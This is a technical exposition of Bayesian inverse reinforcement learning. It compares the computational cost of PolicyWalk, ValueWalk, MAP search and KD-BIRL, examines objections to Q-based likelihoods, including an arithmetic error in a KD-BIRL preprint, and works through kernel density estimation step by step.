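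Suppose the two-state world starts at r_A = 0 and r_B = 1, where the optimal policy is to head for B, and only r_B changes, in steps of 0.5. Under this policy, in A, staying is worth 8.1 r_B and moving is worth 9 r_B. In B, staying is worth 10 r_B and moving is worth 9.1 r_B. A proposal of r_B = 0.5 halves all four values, so heading for B is still optimal and PolicyWalk doesn't need to run policy iteration. Suppose the walk later reaches r_B = 0 and proposes −0.5. The old policy's values in A are now −4.05 for staying and −4.5 for moving, so the policy is no longer optimal. One round of policy iteration finds the new optimal policy, which is to head for A from both states. In this world, PolicyWalk needs policy iteration only when d changes sign.

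Larger worlds have many more boundaries to cross, but Ramachandran and Amir expect the new policy to differ only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds should be enough. The saving also depends on δ. Small steps seldom change the optimal policy, but successive samples are then nearly identical, so the walk needs more of them. The policy changes more often with large steps, and the walk also rejects more of them.

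Ramachandran and Amir also prove that with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. Their proof leaves out the normaliser and requires the largest allowed reward to shrink in proportion to 1/|S|. If α stays fixed, shrinking the rewards changes the posterior, because it makes the assumed demonstrator more random. They consider the shrinking harmless because scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. If the rewards keep their size, the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the bound doesn't apply to infinite state spaces.

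### Measured times

Operation counts leave out the number of MCMC steps needed for a useful sample. Successive samples resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. The time per effective sample is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps needed to gain one effective sample.

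In 2024 Bajgar and colleagues measured this time for PolicyWalk and two samplers they wrote themselves. The first is a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose distant rewards that are still probable. The second, ValueWalk, also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but proposes values and computes the rewards from them, so it needs no forward solve.

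The smallest test was a 3 × 3 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner, a penalty of 30 in the cell next to it, and 50 demonstrated steps. The posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk showed no statistically significant difference for any of the nine rewards, but PolicyWalk needed far more samples. Bajgar and colleagues collected a million from it, compared with 1,000 from each of the other two methods. They then repeated the timing on 6 × 6 and 12 × 12 grids.

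| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would need almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, the Hamiltonian version about five hours, and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Going from 9 to 144 states multiplies PolicyWalk's time by 287, but ValueWalk's by less than 4.

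The forward solve explains only part of the speed gap between PolicyWalk and ValueWalk. Both versions of PolicyWalk solve for each new reward, yet at 144 states the Hamiltonian version is 13 times faster, mainly because its samples are less correlated. ValueWalk, with the same type of sampler, is another 24 times faster. The factor of 24 is the better estimate of how much the forward solves slow PolicyWalk down, although a walk through values may also mix differently from a walk through rewards.

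### Why gradients through the solve are awkward

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the rewards, which means differentiating Q*. Choi and Kim prove that Q* is a convex function of the rewards and differentiable almost everywhere. As long as the optimal policy stays the same, Q* is linear in the rewards, and the inverse matrix that PolicyWalk uses gives its slopes. The slope jumps where the optimal policy changes. In the two-state world with r_A = 0, for example, Q*(B,stay) is 10 r_B when r_B is positive but 1.9 r_B when r_B is negative.

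The jumps cancel in the two-state likelihood because the gap between the actions is 0.9d on both sides of zero, but in general they leave kinks. For their Hamiltonian version of PolicyWalk, Bajgar and colleagues treat the optimal policy as constant when they differentiate, which is correct except at the boundaries. Gradients are therefore available in a small finite world, but each one requires a forward solve, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo usually computes several gradients for each sample.

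If a neural network learns the Q-values from experience, there is no matrix to invert. Chan and van der Schaar consider it extremely impractical to differentiate through the training instead, because this requires tracing how a change in the reward would have altered every update to the network, and the number of updates grows without limit as environments become more complex. They also point out that ordinary reinforcement learning finds the Q-values for only one reward, while the gradient depends on how those values would change for nearby rewards.

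### Where exact evaluation stops being possible

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, gives the example of a quadrotor helicopter that moves in a vertical plane. Its state consists of two positions, an angle, and their rates of change. Dividing these into steps of 1 cm, 1 cm/s, π/16 radians and π/16 radians per second produces more than 10^10 states for an area one metre square. Storing one value for each state takes 80 gigabytes, and each proposed reward needs a new set of values.

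Describing the reward by a few features gives the random walk fewer dimensions to explore, but each solve still covers the whole state space.

For problems of this size, researchers usually train a neural network to approximate the Q-values or the policy. Chan and van der Schaar note that training a deep Q-network, which predicts Q-values, easily takes hours, and that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have to repeat this thousands of times. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, report that generating one posterior sample for an Atari game takes more than ten hours of training. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century, or about six weeks if training were a thousand times faster. A single chain can't be split among machines because each proposal depends on the chain's current position.

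Starting from a network trained on a similar reward might save time, but Brown and Niekum see no guarantee that it will. Methods that transfer old results without further training give bounds on a policy's value that they consider too loose for computing likelihood ratios. They instead use demonstrations that people have ranked from worse to better. The likelihood of the rankings depends only on the total reward of each demonstration, so computing it requires no forward solve. Once they had trained a network to supply the reward features, generating 100,000 samples this way took about five minutes on a laptop.

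A learned Q-function also adds an error of unknown size to the likelihood. If the network overestimates the observed action's advantage over the alternatives by 0.1 at every step, then with α = 3 and 50 observations, the error can inflate the likelihood by a factor of up to e^15, or about 3 million. An MCMC walk using these likelihoods could converge to the wrong distribution, however long it runs.

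Unknown transitions are a problem even in small worlds, because Q* depends on where every action leads, including actions the demonstrator never took. If a demonstrator in the two-state world always stays in B, an observer can't learn from its behaviour what moving from B would do. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating each transition probability by counting how often the transition occurs in the demonstrations, but this gives no estimate for an action that never occurs. The more principled option they describe is to infer the transitions and the rewards together. The transition probabilities then no longer cancel, and the posterior also depends on a prior over transitions. An observer with a simulator can try the missing actions, but generating the simulated experience takes computation.

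In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues still called repeated planning "a notorious obstacle" and wrote that earlier Bayesian methods generally work only in finite worlds or in continuous ones with a few dimensions. They made an exception for AVRIL, a faster method, but objected that it leaves out important parts of the uncertainty.

### Changing only the rewards that matter

Early attempts to reduce the computation mostly lowered the number of times the MDP had to be solved. In a large world, PolicyWalk wastes many of these solves testing reward changes at states far from any demonstration. Such changes barely affect the posterior, so the walk accepts nearly all of them and the estimate drifts.

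How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore focus the inference on states similar to those the demonstrator visited. The user supplies a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. The sampler picks a state at random and changes its reward with a probability that is higher for states closer to the demonstrations. They also push the walk towards the posterior's peak with a cooling schedule, which raises the ratio of posterior densities to a growing power before each proposed change is accepted or rejected.

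Michini tested the method on a 15 × 15 grid divided into five rooms, with 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The demonstrator took the optimal action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The original sampler took about 600 proposals to settle on a reward, and the optimal policy for that reward disagreed with about 500 of the 5,000 demonstrated choices. Cooling alone made it settle about three times faster, with the same number of disagreements. Cooling and the kernel together made it settle about ten times faster and cut the disagreements by about half. A narrow kernel, which leaves more states out, was faster than a wide one but less accurate.

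The sampler still solves the entire Markov decision process for every proposal, so the gain comes from needing fewer proposals. However, the sampler distorts the posterior. Rewards far from the demonstrations stay near their starting value, which is the most probable value under the prior, so the samples show almost no uncertainty about the states where the data are least informative. Anyone using the posterior to decide where to request another demonstration would be badly misled.

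Cooling distorts the rest of the distribution. In Michini's test, the power started at 25 and kept rising. In the two-state example with eight choices out of ten, d = 1 has 0.81 times the likelihood of the peak. Raised to the 25th power, that ratio falls below 0.01, so a plausible reward almost disappears from the samples. Cooling is reasonable for finding one good reward, but the spread of the samples no longer measures uncertainty.

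Michini's thesis also shortens the solve itself with real-time dynamic programming, which first computes values only for the demonstrated states and those one step away. It then simulates the best policy found so far, adds any new states that the simulation reaches, and repeats until there are none. On large grids this was about ten times faster than exact methods. It can miss a distant reward that the simulations never reach, and the likelihood is then wrong.

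### Finding only the peak

Choi and Kim drop sampling and search for the posterior's peak, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Their algorithm follows the gradient uphill from a starting reward. It stores every optimal policy it finds and the linear inequalities that define the rewards for which that policy is optimal. When a new reward satisfies a stored policy's inequalities, the algorithm reuses that policy and its gradient calculation instead of solving for the policy again. This caching made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. On a 24 × 24 grid, the search converged much sooner than MCMC, and the gap widened as the number of reward features increased.

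Choi and Kim argue that the posterior's peak is also a better estimate than its mean. The mean averages over rewards that conflict with the observed behaviour, and they give a five-state example where the optimal policy for the mean differs from the demonstrator's. In a simulated car race, a demonstrator that preferred speed reached the goal in about 20 steps. A policy trained on the peak reward took 25, and one trained on the MCMC mean took 33.

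Their grid results don't fully support their summary that the peak is consistently better than the mean. With the correct Gaussian prior, the peak beat the mean in all four comparisons, both in the value of the resulting policy and in the distance from the true reward weights. With a uniform prior, the peak was further from the true weights than the mean in all four, and its policy was worse in one. Where the mean did worse, the comparison also can't show whether the mean is a weaker estimate or the random walk had not fully converged.

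This example is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that planning with the posterior mean minimises the expected loss, because a policy can have the lowest average loss over the posterior and still differ from what the demonstrator did. In the earlier example of a two-peaked posterior, planning with the mean gave the right decision, while planning with the peak gave the wrong one.

The peak is a single estimate, so it gives no measure of uncertainty, and if the posterior has several peaks, the search may stop at a lower one. The method also still needs a forward solve whenever it reaches a reward that no stored policy covers, so it doesn't help when a single solve takes ten hours.

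### Solving for a fixed set of rewards

If there are only a few candidate rewards, an observer can solve for each one once and reuse the results. Michini's method, which explains a demonstration as a series of subgoals, does this. Each candidate reward is positive in one state the demonstrator visited and zero everywhere else, so there are no more candidates than visited states. In a test on a 20 × 20 grid, solving for the candidates took 15 seconds at the start. Each sampling step then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 seconds for standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

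Allowing only single-state rewards is a severe restriction, and a fixed list can't cover all the reward functions that assign a separate number to each state. KD-BIRL also solves for a set of rewards in advance, but it uses the resulting demonstrations to estimate the likelihood of rewards outside the set.

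## Restrictions and objections: what the Q-based likelihood assumes

Besides the computation that forward solves require, critics object to how much Q-based methods assume. They usually cite the assumptions that the world is finite with known transitions, that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula with a known α, that the reward is either a table or a weighted sum of features, and that all demonstrations come from one task. Some of these assumptions are part of the likelihood, but others are needed only for particular algorithms, such as PolicyWalk.

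### Where each restriction comes from

| Requirement | Source | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of states | The algorithm, which stores one value per state | A function that predicts Q-values from a description of the state |
| Known transitions | The likelihood, because Q* depends on where actions lead | A simulator, or joint inference of transitions and rewards |
| Boltzmann choices | The likelihood | Another model of the demonstrator |
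| Known α | The likelihood | A prior over α, or behaviour under a known reward |
| Tabular or linear reward | The prior | A prior over a wider class of functions |
| One reward behind all demonstrations | The likelihood | A model that sorts demonstrations by reward |

The restriction to finite worlds is the easiest to drop. ValueWalk and AVRIL keep the Boltzmann likelihood and handle continuous states by fitting a function that predicts Q-values.

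Transitions are harder to do without, and KD-BIRL often needs them too. Bajgar and colleagues left KD-BIRL out of their 2024 comparison because they considered access to the environment fundamental to it, and their comparison gave the methods no such access. KD-BIRL does need that access when the observer has to generate the training demonstrations, as Mandyam, Li and colleagues did in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the preprint of the KD-BIRL paper. An observer who already has demonstrations with known rewards can skip that step, but few people have such data.

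Assuming that α is known is less restrictive than it seems. Behaviour in one task can't separate α from the scale of the rewards, but α can be estimated from the same demonstrator's choices in a task with a known reward. If d is known to be 1 in that task and 80% of the choices lead to B, then α = ln(4)/0.9 = 1.54. If the demonstrator is equally reliable in the test task and 80% of the choices there also lead to B, the best estimate of d is again 1. KD-BIRL's training tasks could therefore also be used to estimate α for a Q-based method.

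### Richer rewards, mixed groups and occasional slips

Researchers had relaxed several of these restrictions long before KD-BIRL. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear inverse reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. The reward can then rise and then fall as a feature increases, or level off. They kept the maximum entropy model of behaviour, so they still have to run a forward solve for each reward they try.

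Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for multiple reward functions*, dropped the assumption of a single reward. Their model sorts the demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward, and infers the number of groups from the data. Suppose ten people in the two-state world always head for B and ten others always head for A. With a single reward, the Boltzmann likelihood peaks at d = 0, which describes none of them. A model with two groups can give one group a positive d and the other a negative d. But each time a sampler proposes a new reward for either group, it still has to solve the MDP under that reward.

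The Boltzmann formula is also optional. *Robust Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with sparse behavior noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) assumes a demonstrator who behaves rationally apart from occasional deviations. In a simple version for the two-state world, the demonstrator takes the better action 90% of the time, whatever the size of d. Eight choices of B out of ten then have a likelihood of 0.9^8 × 0.1^2 = 0.0043 for every positive d and 0.1^8 × 0.9^2 = 0.000000008 for every negative d. The observer becomes almost certain that B is better but learns nothing about how much better. Under the Boltzmann model, the likelihood of the same ten choices peaks at d = 1.54 and d = 5 is implausible, but only because the model assumes that worse mistakes are rarer.

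Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge these extensions but object that they all still depend on Q-values and so have the same computational problems. They mention an exception, a variant of Michini's method that compares the observed action with the one a feedback controller would take towards a candidate goal. This variant needs no Q-values, but it needs a controller that can respond immediately in any state.

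Bajgar and colleagues answer the charge of inflexibility by pointing out that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can use any model of the demonstrator, including models of irrational behaviour. Each model gives a different likelihood, and the model itself can be treated as partly unknown. They are right, but this flexibility doesn't reduce the computation. To recognise a mistake, the observer has to know what the demonstrator should have done, which usually requires a forward solve. The observer also has to choose a model, and may choose the wrong one.

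### What a wrong behaviour model does to the inferred reward

General statistical theory describes where a posterior ends up when no parameter value makes the model correct. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, show that the data then lead towards the parameter whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a demonstrator who actually chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), this is the reward that minimises

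Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / p(a|s,R)],

where ρ(s) is the share of the observations made in state s. When the model is correct, the true reward brings the sum to zero whatever the shares are. When the model is wrong, the answer can depend on where we happened to watch.

In this example, the two-state world has a true d of 1, and the observer assumes the Boltzmann model with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the value of d that the posterior converges to after many observations of each demonstrator.

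| Demonstrator | Observations | Choices leading to B | Inferred d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the assumed model | Any | 71.1% | 1 |
| Takes the worse action 5% of the time | Any | 95% | 3.27 |
| Discounts by 0.45 instead of 0.9 | Any | 61.1% | 0.5 |
| Has a habit of staying | One long trajectory | 71.1% | 1 |
| Has a habit of staying | Single choices from A | 35.5% | −0.66 |

The demonstrator who slips 5% of the time would produce the same estimate of 3.27 whether the true d were 0.1 or 50. The shortsighted demonstrator appears to care about B half as much as it really does. Both still choose the better action more often than the worse one, so the observer gets the sign of d right and would plan correctly in this world. The size of d would matter if we had to weigh B against something else, such as the effort of getting there.

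The habit distorts the inferred reward more. This demonstrator stays put half the time without thinking and otherwise chooses as the Boltzmann model predicts. From A it moves to B only 35.5% of the time, so an observer who always places it in A concludes that it prefers A. An agent planning with that reward stays in A forever and earns 0 instead of 9. From B, the habit biases the estimate the other way, and an observer who watches only there infers a d of 1.98. Over one long trajectory, the two errors happen to cancel exactly, because the habit makes the demonstrator switch states less often without changing the share of time it spends in each.

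None of this is visible in the posterior. With 1,000 choices from A and a flat prior, it has a standard deviation of about 0.07 around −0.66, so the true value is more than 20 standard deviations away. The estimate of −0.66 perfectly predicts what the demonstrator will do next from A, but it is useless for learning what the demonstrator values.

One common precaution is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, so that the data count for less. Bissiri and colleagues discuss several ways of setting w, such as matching the posterior's intervals to frequentist confidence intervals or deciding how many observations the prior is worth, but don't recommend one over the others. In this example, w = 0.1 widens the standard deviation to about 0.23 but leaves the centre at −0.66, still seven standard deviations from the truth. Lowering w can correct overconfidence, but correcting the centre requires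 a better model of the demonstrator.

The weight w is easy to confuse with α. Doubling α halves the d at which the likelihood peaks, while doubling w narrows the peak without moving it. The cooling schedule from How and Michini works like a very large w.

### Is a Q-based posterior a Bayesian posterior?

In the 2023 preprint, Mandyam and colleagues make a more fundamental objection. The exponential of αQ*, they argue, is a loss function in disguise and not a true likelihood, so the result is a "Gibbs posterior" without the usual Bayesian guarantees. A Gibbs posterior has the form

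posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × exp(−w × loss(R, data)),

where the loss measures how badly a reward fits the data. Statisticians use it when they can say what a good fit is but can't write down a probability model.

The objection is correct only if the Boltzmann formula omits the normaliser over actions. In that case the loss is −Q* and α takes the place of w. With the normaliser, the formula gives probabilities that sum to one, the loss is −log p(a|s,R), and with w = 1 the Gibbs formula reduces to Bayes' theorem. The preprint doesn't specify which version it refers to.

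*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes loss-based posteriors that correspond to a likelihood, which can be read as beliefs, from those that are only optimal randomised decision rules. In the second case, even the prior shouldn't be read as a belief. The paper recommends that users report the loss and its scale, the weight and how they chose it, and which reading they intend. For a Q-based posterior, a paper could follow this advice by stating the normaliser and α.

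The missing guarantee is consistency, which means that as demonstrations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that predict the demonstrator's true behaviour. In the 2024 journal version, Mandyam and colleagues describe their proof for KD-BIRL as the first such guarantee for a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. They show that the kernel estimate converges to the true likelihood, then rely on a theorem that Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965. The theorem's main conditions are that the data come from the assumed model, that the prior gives some weight to rewards close to the true one, and that different behaviours can be distinguished with enough data.

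Like a kernel estimate, the exact Boltzmann likelihood can meet these conditions if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model. In the two-state world, the share of choices leading to B approaches sigmoid(0.9αd) as demonstrations accumulate, and for a known α only one value of d matches it. The normalised Q-based posterior is therefore consistent there. If the demonstrator doesn't follow the model, the guarantee fails, as it would for any likelihood whose model is wrong.

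### The charge of irrational updates

A version of the preprint from October 2023 goes further and argues that Q-based likelihoods can produce "irrational" updates. The standard of rationality comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, the published version of the 2013 preprint. They set five conditions for a rule that turns a prior and a loss into a posterior:

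1. Updating on two pieces of data one after the other gives the same result as updating on both together.
2. Restricting attention to a subset of the possibilities gives the same result before the update as after it.
3. If the loss is larger for every possibility in a set A and unchanged outside it, the posterior probability of A is smaller.
4. A loss that is the same for every possibility leaves the prior unchanged.
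5. Adding a constant to the loss makes no difference.

The KD-BIRL preprint restates these conditions for rewards and gives a counterexample to the third, but the counterexample fails because of an arithmetic error. It compares two posterior probabilities, e^−1/(1 + e^−1) and 0.3775, which is e^−0.5/(1 + e^−0.5). These are the posterior probabilities of one of two rewards with equal prior probability when its loss is 1 or 0.5, respectively, and the other reward's loss is 0. Condition 3 requires the first to be smaller. The preprint gives it as 0.3873, which would narrowly violate the condition, but the correct value is 0.269, which satisfies it.

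Let a be the sum of prior × exp(−loss) over the rewards in A, and b the same sum over all other rewards. The posterior probability of A is a/(a + b). Raising the loss on A reduces a and doesn't change b, so the posterior probability of A falls for any choice of numbers that keeps both sums positive and finite. This holds for any loss, including one built from Q-values.

The conditions restrict the rule for using the loss, not the loss itself, and Bissiri and colleagues prove that they lead to the exponential form, which the preprint claims violates them. In *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, Bissiri and Walker (2018) use slightly different axioms and start with two possibilities. Their axioms imply that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times a function of the difference in loss. Updating in two steps must match updating in one, so the function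 for a sum of losses must be the product of the functions for each. Adding the disputed condition, that a larger loss never makes a possibility more probable, leaves only exp(−λ × loss difference) with a positive λ. In the unnormalised Q-based formula, λ is α, so violating this condition would require a negative α, which describes a demonstrator who prefers worse actions.

Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee that an update makes sense. Suppose the two-state observer fixes r_A at 0 and α at 1, considers only d = 0 and d = 1 with equal prior probabilities, and then sees one choice made in A.

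| Posterior probability of d = 1 | After "stay" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, with normaliser | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| exp(αQ*), without normaliser | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |

Staying in A has a larger loss than moving if d = 1, and the same loss if d = 0, so condition 3 applies. Both versions satisfy it, because d = 1 is less probable after "stay" than after "move". The unnormalised version is therefore coherent here, but it still wrongly favours d = 1 when the demonstrator stays in A, as before. The preprint would have had a good case if it had objected to the missing normaliser.

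### What remains of the objections

The 2024 journal version by Mandyam and colleagues no longer makes the argument about irrational updates. Its remaining objections to Q-values are practical. Q* is hard to learn from a small number of demonstrations, and if the chosen class of functions can't represent Q*, the estimate won't converge to it even with unlimited data.

Both points are fair criticisms of methods that fit a Q-function to demonstrations, as AVRIL does. They don't apply to a finite world with known transitions, where the observer computes Q* from the candidate reward and the transitions, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. In large worlds the criticisms are serious, but KD-BIRL has a similar weakness. It usually describes states and actions by a few features to keep the number of unknowns small, and Mandyam and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption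 that these features capture everything relevant. If the features leave out something the demonstrator cares about, more data won't fix that either.

A stronger argument for estimating the likelihood is that the observer needn't know the formula behind the demonstrator's choices. Suppose the demonstrator with the habit of staying is always observed from A, and the training demonstrations come from people with the same habit. Those with d = 1 then also move to B 35.5% of the time, so an observer who compares the test demonstrator with them can infer the right d without knowing about the habit.

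This advantage disappears if the training demonstrations come from a simulator that doesn't reproduce the habit. In their simulated experiments, Mandyam and colleagues generate these demonstrations from policies that are optimal for each training reward. An optimal agent with d = 1 always leaves A, and one with d = −1 always stays there. The test demonstrator stays in A 64.5% of the time, so it looks more like the agent that prefers A. The estimated likelihood therefore favors the wrong sign of d, as the Boltzmann model did.

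## Estimating the likelihood with kernels, step by step

KD-BIRL relies mainly on demonstrations from agents with similar, known rewards to estimate how often a state-action pair would occur under a new reward. It does this with kernel density estimation, a statistical method from around 1960 that is simple enough to do by hand on a small example.

### Turning data points into a density

Suppose a bus was 2, 3 and 7 minutes late on three days, and we want the probability density of its delay. We could assume that delays follow a bell curve and fit its centre and width. Kernel density estimation doesn't assume a particular shape. It places a smooth bump on each observation and averages the bumps:

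p̂(x) = (1/(n h)) Σ_i K((x − x_i)/h)

Here n is the number of observations, the kernel K sets the shape of each bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. With the usual Gaussian kernel, K(u) = exp(−u²/2)/√(2π), each bump is a bell curve with standard deviation h. The estimate is high where many bumps overlap and low where few observations are nearby.

With h = 1, the estimated density is 0.235 at 2.5 minutes, almost all of it from the two shorter delays, and 0.037 at 5 minutes, in the gap. These figures depend heavily on h. With h = 0.1, the bumps at 2 and 3 barely touch, so a delay of 2.5 minutes looks practically impossible. With h = 3, the density is 0.102 at 2.5 minutes and 0.098 at 5, so the estimate no longer shows the gap. According to *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017), the shape of the kernel matters far less than h.

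Chen splits the error at a point into two parts. Smoothing flattens peaks and fills in valleys, which causes a systematic error proportional to h². The limited sample causes a random error proportional to 1/√(n h^q), where q is the number of components in x. Halving h cuts the systematic error to a quarter but multiplies the random error by 1.4 in one dimension and by 32 in ten. The estimate converges to the true density if h shrinks towards zero slowly enough for n h^q to keep growing.

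### Making the density depend on something else

Suppose we also know that the rainfall on the three days was 0, 1 and 5 mm. We now want the density of the delay y given the rainfall x, which is the joint density divided by the density of x:

p(y|x) = p(x,y) / p(x)

We can estimate the numerator and the denominator separately with kernels. For the joint density, each example contributes a bump in y multiplied by a bump in x. Dividing by the estimate for x alone gives

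p̂(y|x) = Σ_j K_h(y − y_j) K_h′(x − x_j) / Σ_l K_h′(x − x_l),

where K_h is a bump of width h in y and K_h′ a bump of width h′ in x. The number of examples cancels. Holmes, Gray and Isbell (2007), in *Fast Nonparametric Conditional Density Estimation*, call this the Nadaraya-Watson estimator and explain it as a weighted average: each y_j counts in proportion to how near its x_j is to the x in question.

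With h = 1 minute and h′ = 2 mm, a forecast of 4 mm gives the three days weights of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.66. The density of a 7-minute delay is then 0.262. It would be 0.133 if we ignored rainfall, and it is 0.009 on a dry day. We have never observed a day with 4 mm of rain, so the estimate interpolates from the days we have. For the estimate to converge when x and y are single numbers, Holmes and colleagues require both bandwidths to shrink to zero while the product of the bandwidths and the number of examples grows without limit.

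### The KD-BIRL procedure

In KD-BIRL, the reward function R replaces the rainfall, and the state-action pair (s,a) replaces the delay. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect training demonstrations, each a state-action pair (s_j,a_j) labelled with the reward R_j that its demonstrator was pursuing. If there are none, simulate them. Mandyam and colleagues draw a set of training rewards from a uniform distribution, find an optimal policy for each, and generate the same number of pairs from every policy.
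2. Choose a distance d_s between state-action pairs, a distance d_r between rewards, and the bandwidths h and h′. The default distance is Euclidean for both, with rule-of-thumb bandwidths. If the reward is a linear function of the state, Mandyam and colleagues recommend cosine distance for rewards, which compares their directions and ignores their sizes.
3. Form the estimate p̂(s,a|R) = Σ_j K(d_s((s,a),(s_j,a_j))/h) K′(d_r(R,R_j)/h′) / Σ_l K′(d_r(R,R_l)/h′), where j and l run over all the training pairs.
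4. Multiply the estimates for all the pairs in the test demonstrations, and multiply the result by the prior p(R). This gives the posterior up to a constant.
5. Draw samples of R from that posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Mandyam and colleagues use Stan, a general program for Bayesian inference.

Anyone reimplementing step 3 needs to know which h′ is meant, because Mandyam and colleagues use it in two ways. In the 2023 preprint, they define the kernel as K(u) = exp(−u²), so a reward at distance D gets a weight of exp(−D²/h′²). In the journal version, their proofs use exp(−D²/(2h′)), where h′ is a variance, not a width. At h′ = 0.5, the two weights are exp(−4D²) and exp(−D²), which can give very different posteriors.

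The formula also omits the constants that make each kernel integrate to one. The reward kernel's constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The state-action kernel's constant doesn't cancel there, but it is normally the same for every R, unlike the normaliser in the Q-based formula, so it cancels in the MCMC acceptance ratio.

An exception is a state space with edges, where part of a bump near an edge falls outside the space. The amount of probability lost depends on how often the demonstrators visit the edge, which depends on their reward. This doesn't happen when Mandyam and colleagues give each cell of a grid world its own one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1. Any two different cells are then equally far apart, so no cell is nearer the edge than another.

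For larger worlds, Mandyam and colleagues write the reward in terms of a few features, as R(s,a) = θ · φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a known list of q features and θ is a list of q unknown coefficients. The procedure stays the same, with θ in place of R and θ_j in place of R_j. In the journal version, d_s also compares the features of two pairs instead of the pairs themselves. On a 10 × 10 grid, using the cell's two coordinates as features reduces the number of unknowns from 100 to 2. Having fewer unknowns helps because the random error of a kernel estimate grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

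### When forward solves are still needed

None of the terms in step 3 is a Q-value, so the sampler in step 5 never runs a forward solve. If the observer has to simulate the training demonstrations in step 1, that step needs one solve per training reward to find the policy. With value iteration on the 144-state grid, ten training rewards take about 1.5 × 10^8 operations, compared with 1.5 × 10^13 for a run that does a solve for each of a million proposals. If each solve means training a neural network for ten hours, ten solves take about four days on one machine, or ten hours on ten machines. A single MCMC chain can't run its solves in parallel this way.

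An observer who already has demonstrations with known rewards needs no forward solves to compute the posterior. They also don't need the transition probabilities, because the actions' effects are already reflected in which pairs occur. But this assumes that the training tasks have the same transitions as the test task. If the same action leads somewhere else in the test task, a demonstrator with the same reward will behave differently, and the estimate doesn't account for this.

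Using the posterior still requires planning. An agent that acts on the posterior mean reward has to solve for the optimal policy once. The quality of the inferred reward can be measured by the expected value difference, which is the true reward lost by planning with the inferred one. This takes one solve for each sample included. All these solves can be done after sampling, and the user can choose how many to run.

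### How the case for the method changed

The formula has stayed nearly the same since the first preprint, but Mandyam and colleagues have given different reasons for using it. In their abstract for the 2022 Women in Machine Learning workshop, they mainly stress computation, though they also mention theoretical guarantees. They present KD-BIRL as a way to keep the number of Q-learning runs from depending on the number of MCMC iterations.

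Speed is a good reason to prefer KD-BIRL to PolicyWalk, but not to every Q-based method. In the March 2023 preprint, Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that AVRIL already avoids re-estimating Q* for each sampled reward. They object that it still uses a Q-function in place of what they consider the true likelihood. They therefore give more weight to the statistical argument that estimating the likelihood directly leads to a consistent posterior. The October 2023 version added the claim that Q-based updates are irrational, but that claim depended on an arithmetic error.

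The 2024 journal version starts from a different problem. Mandyam and colleagues describe clinical and biological settings in which researchers have only a few demonstrations of the task they care about, but also have demonstrations and known rewards for related tasks. They argue that existing methods restrict the form of the input data and so can't easily use the data from related tasks. In the preprint, the observer constructs the training data to fit the density, whereas in the journal version, the training data already available are the reason to choose the method.

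This is the most convincing of the three arguments, because a standard Q-based method does ignore the related tasks. It is also the narrowest, because it requires known reward functions. A hospital's records, for example, show what its doctors did but not how they weighed the outcomes. The experiments in the journal version use simulated training tasks, so they don't show how often data with known reward functions exist.

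### The estimate as a weighted average

Many training pairs share the same reward, and grouping them makes the formula much easier to understand. Suppose there are N different training rewards R_1, …, R_N, with m_k pairs for reward R_k. All the pairs in a group have the same reward kernel, so we can take it outside the sum over the group:

p̂(s,a|R) = Σ_k w_k(R) p̂_k(s,a)

The two parts are

w_k(R) = m_k K′(d_r(R,R_k)/h′) / Σ_l m_l K′(d_r(R,R_l)/h′), and

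p̂_k(s,a) = (1/m_k) Σ_(j in group k) K(d_s((s,a),(s_j,a_j))/h).

The second part is an ordinary kernel density estimate of the pairs in training task k and doesn't depend on R. The weights w_k(R) add up to one and depend on R but not on the observed pair. The likelihood of a new reward R is therefore a weighted average of these density estimates, with more weight on training tasks whose rewards are closer to R.

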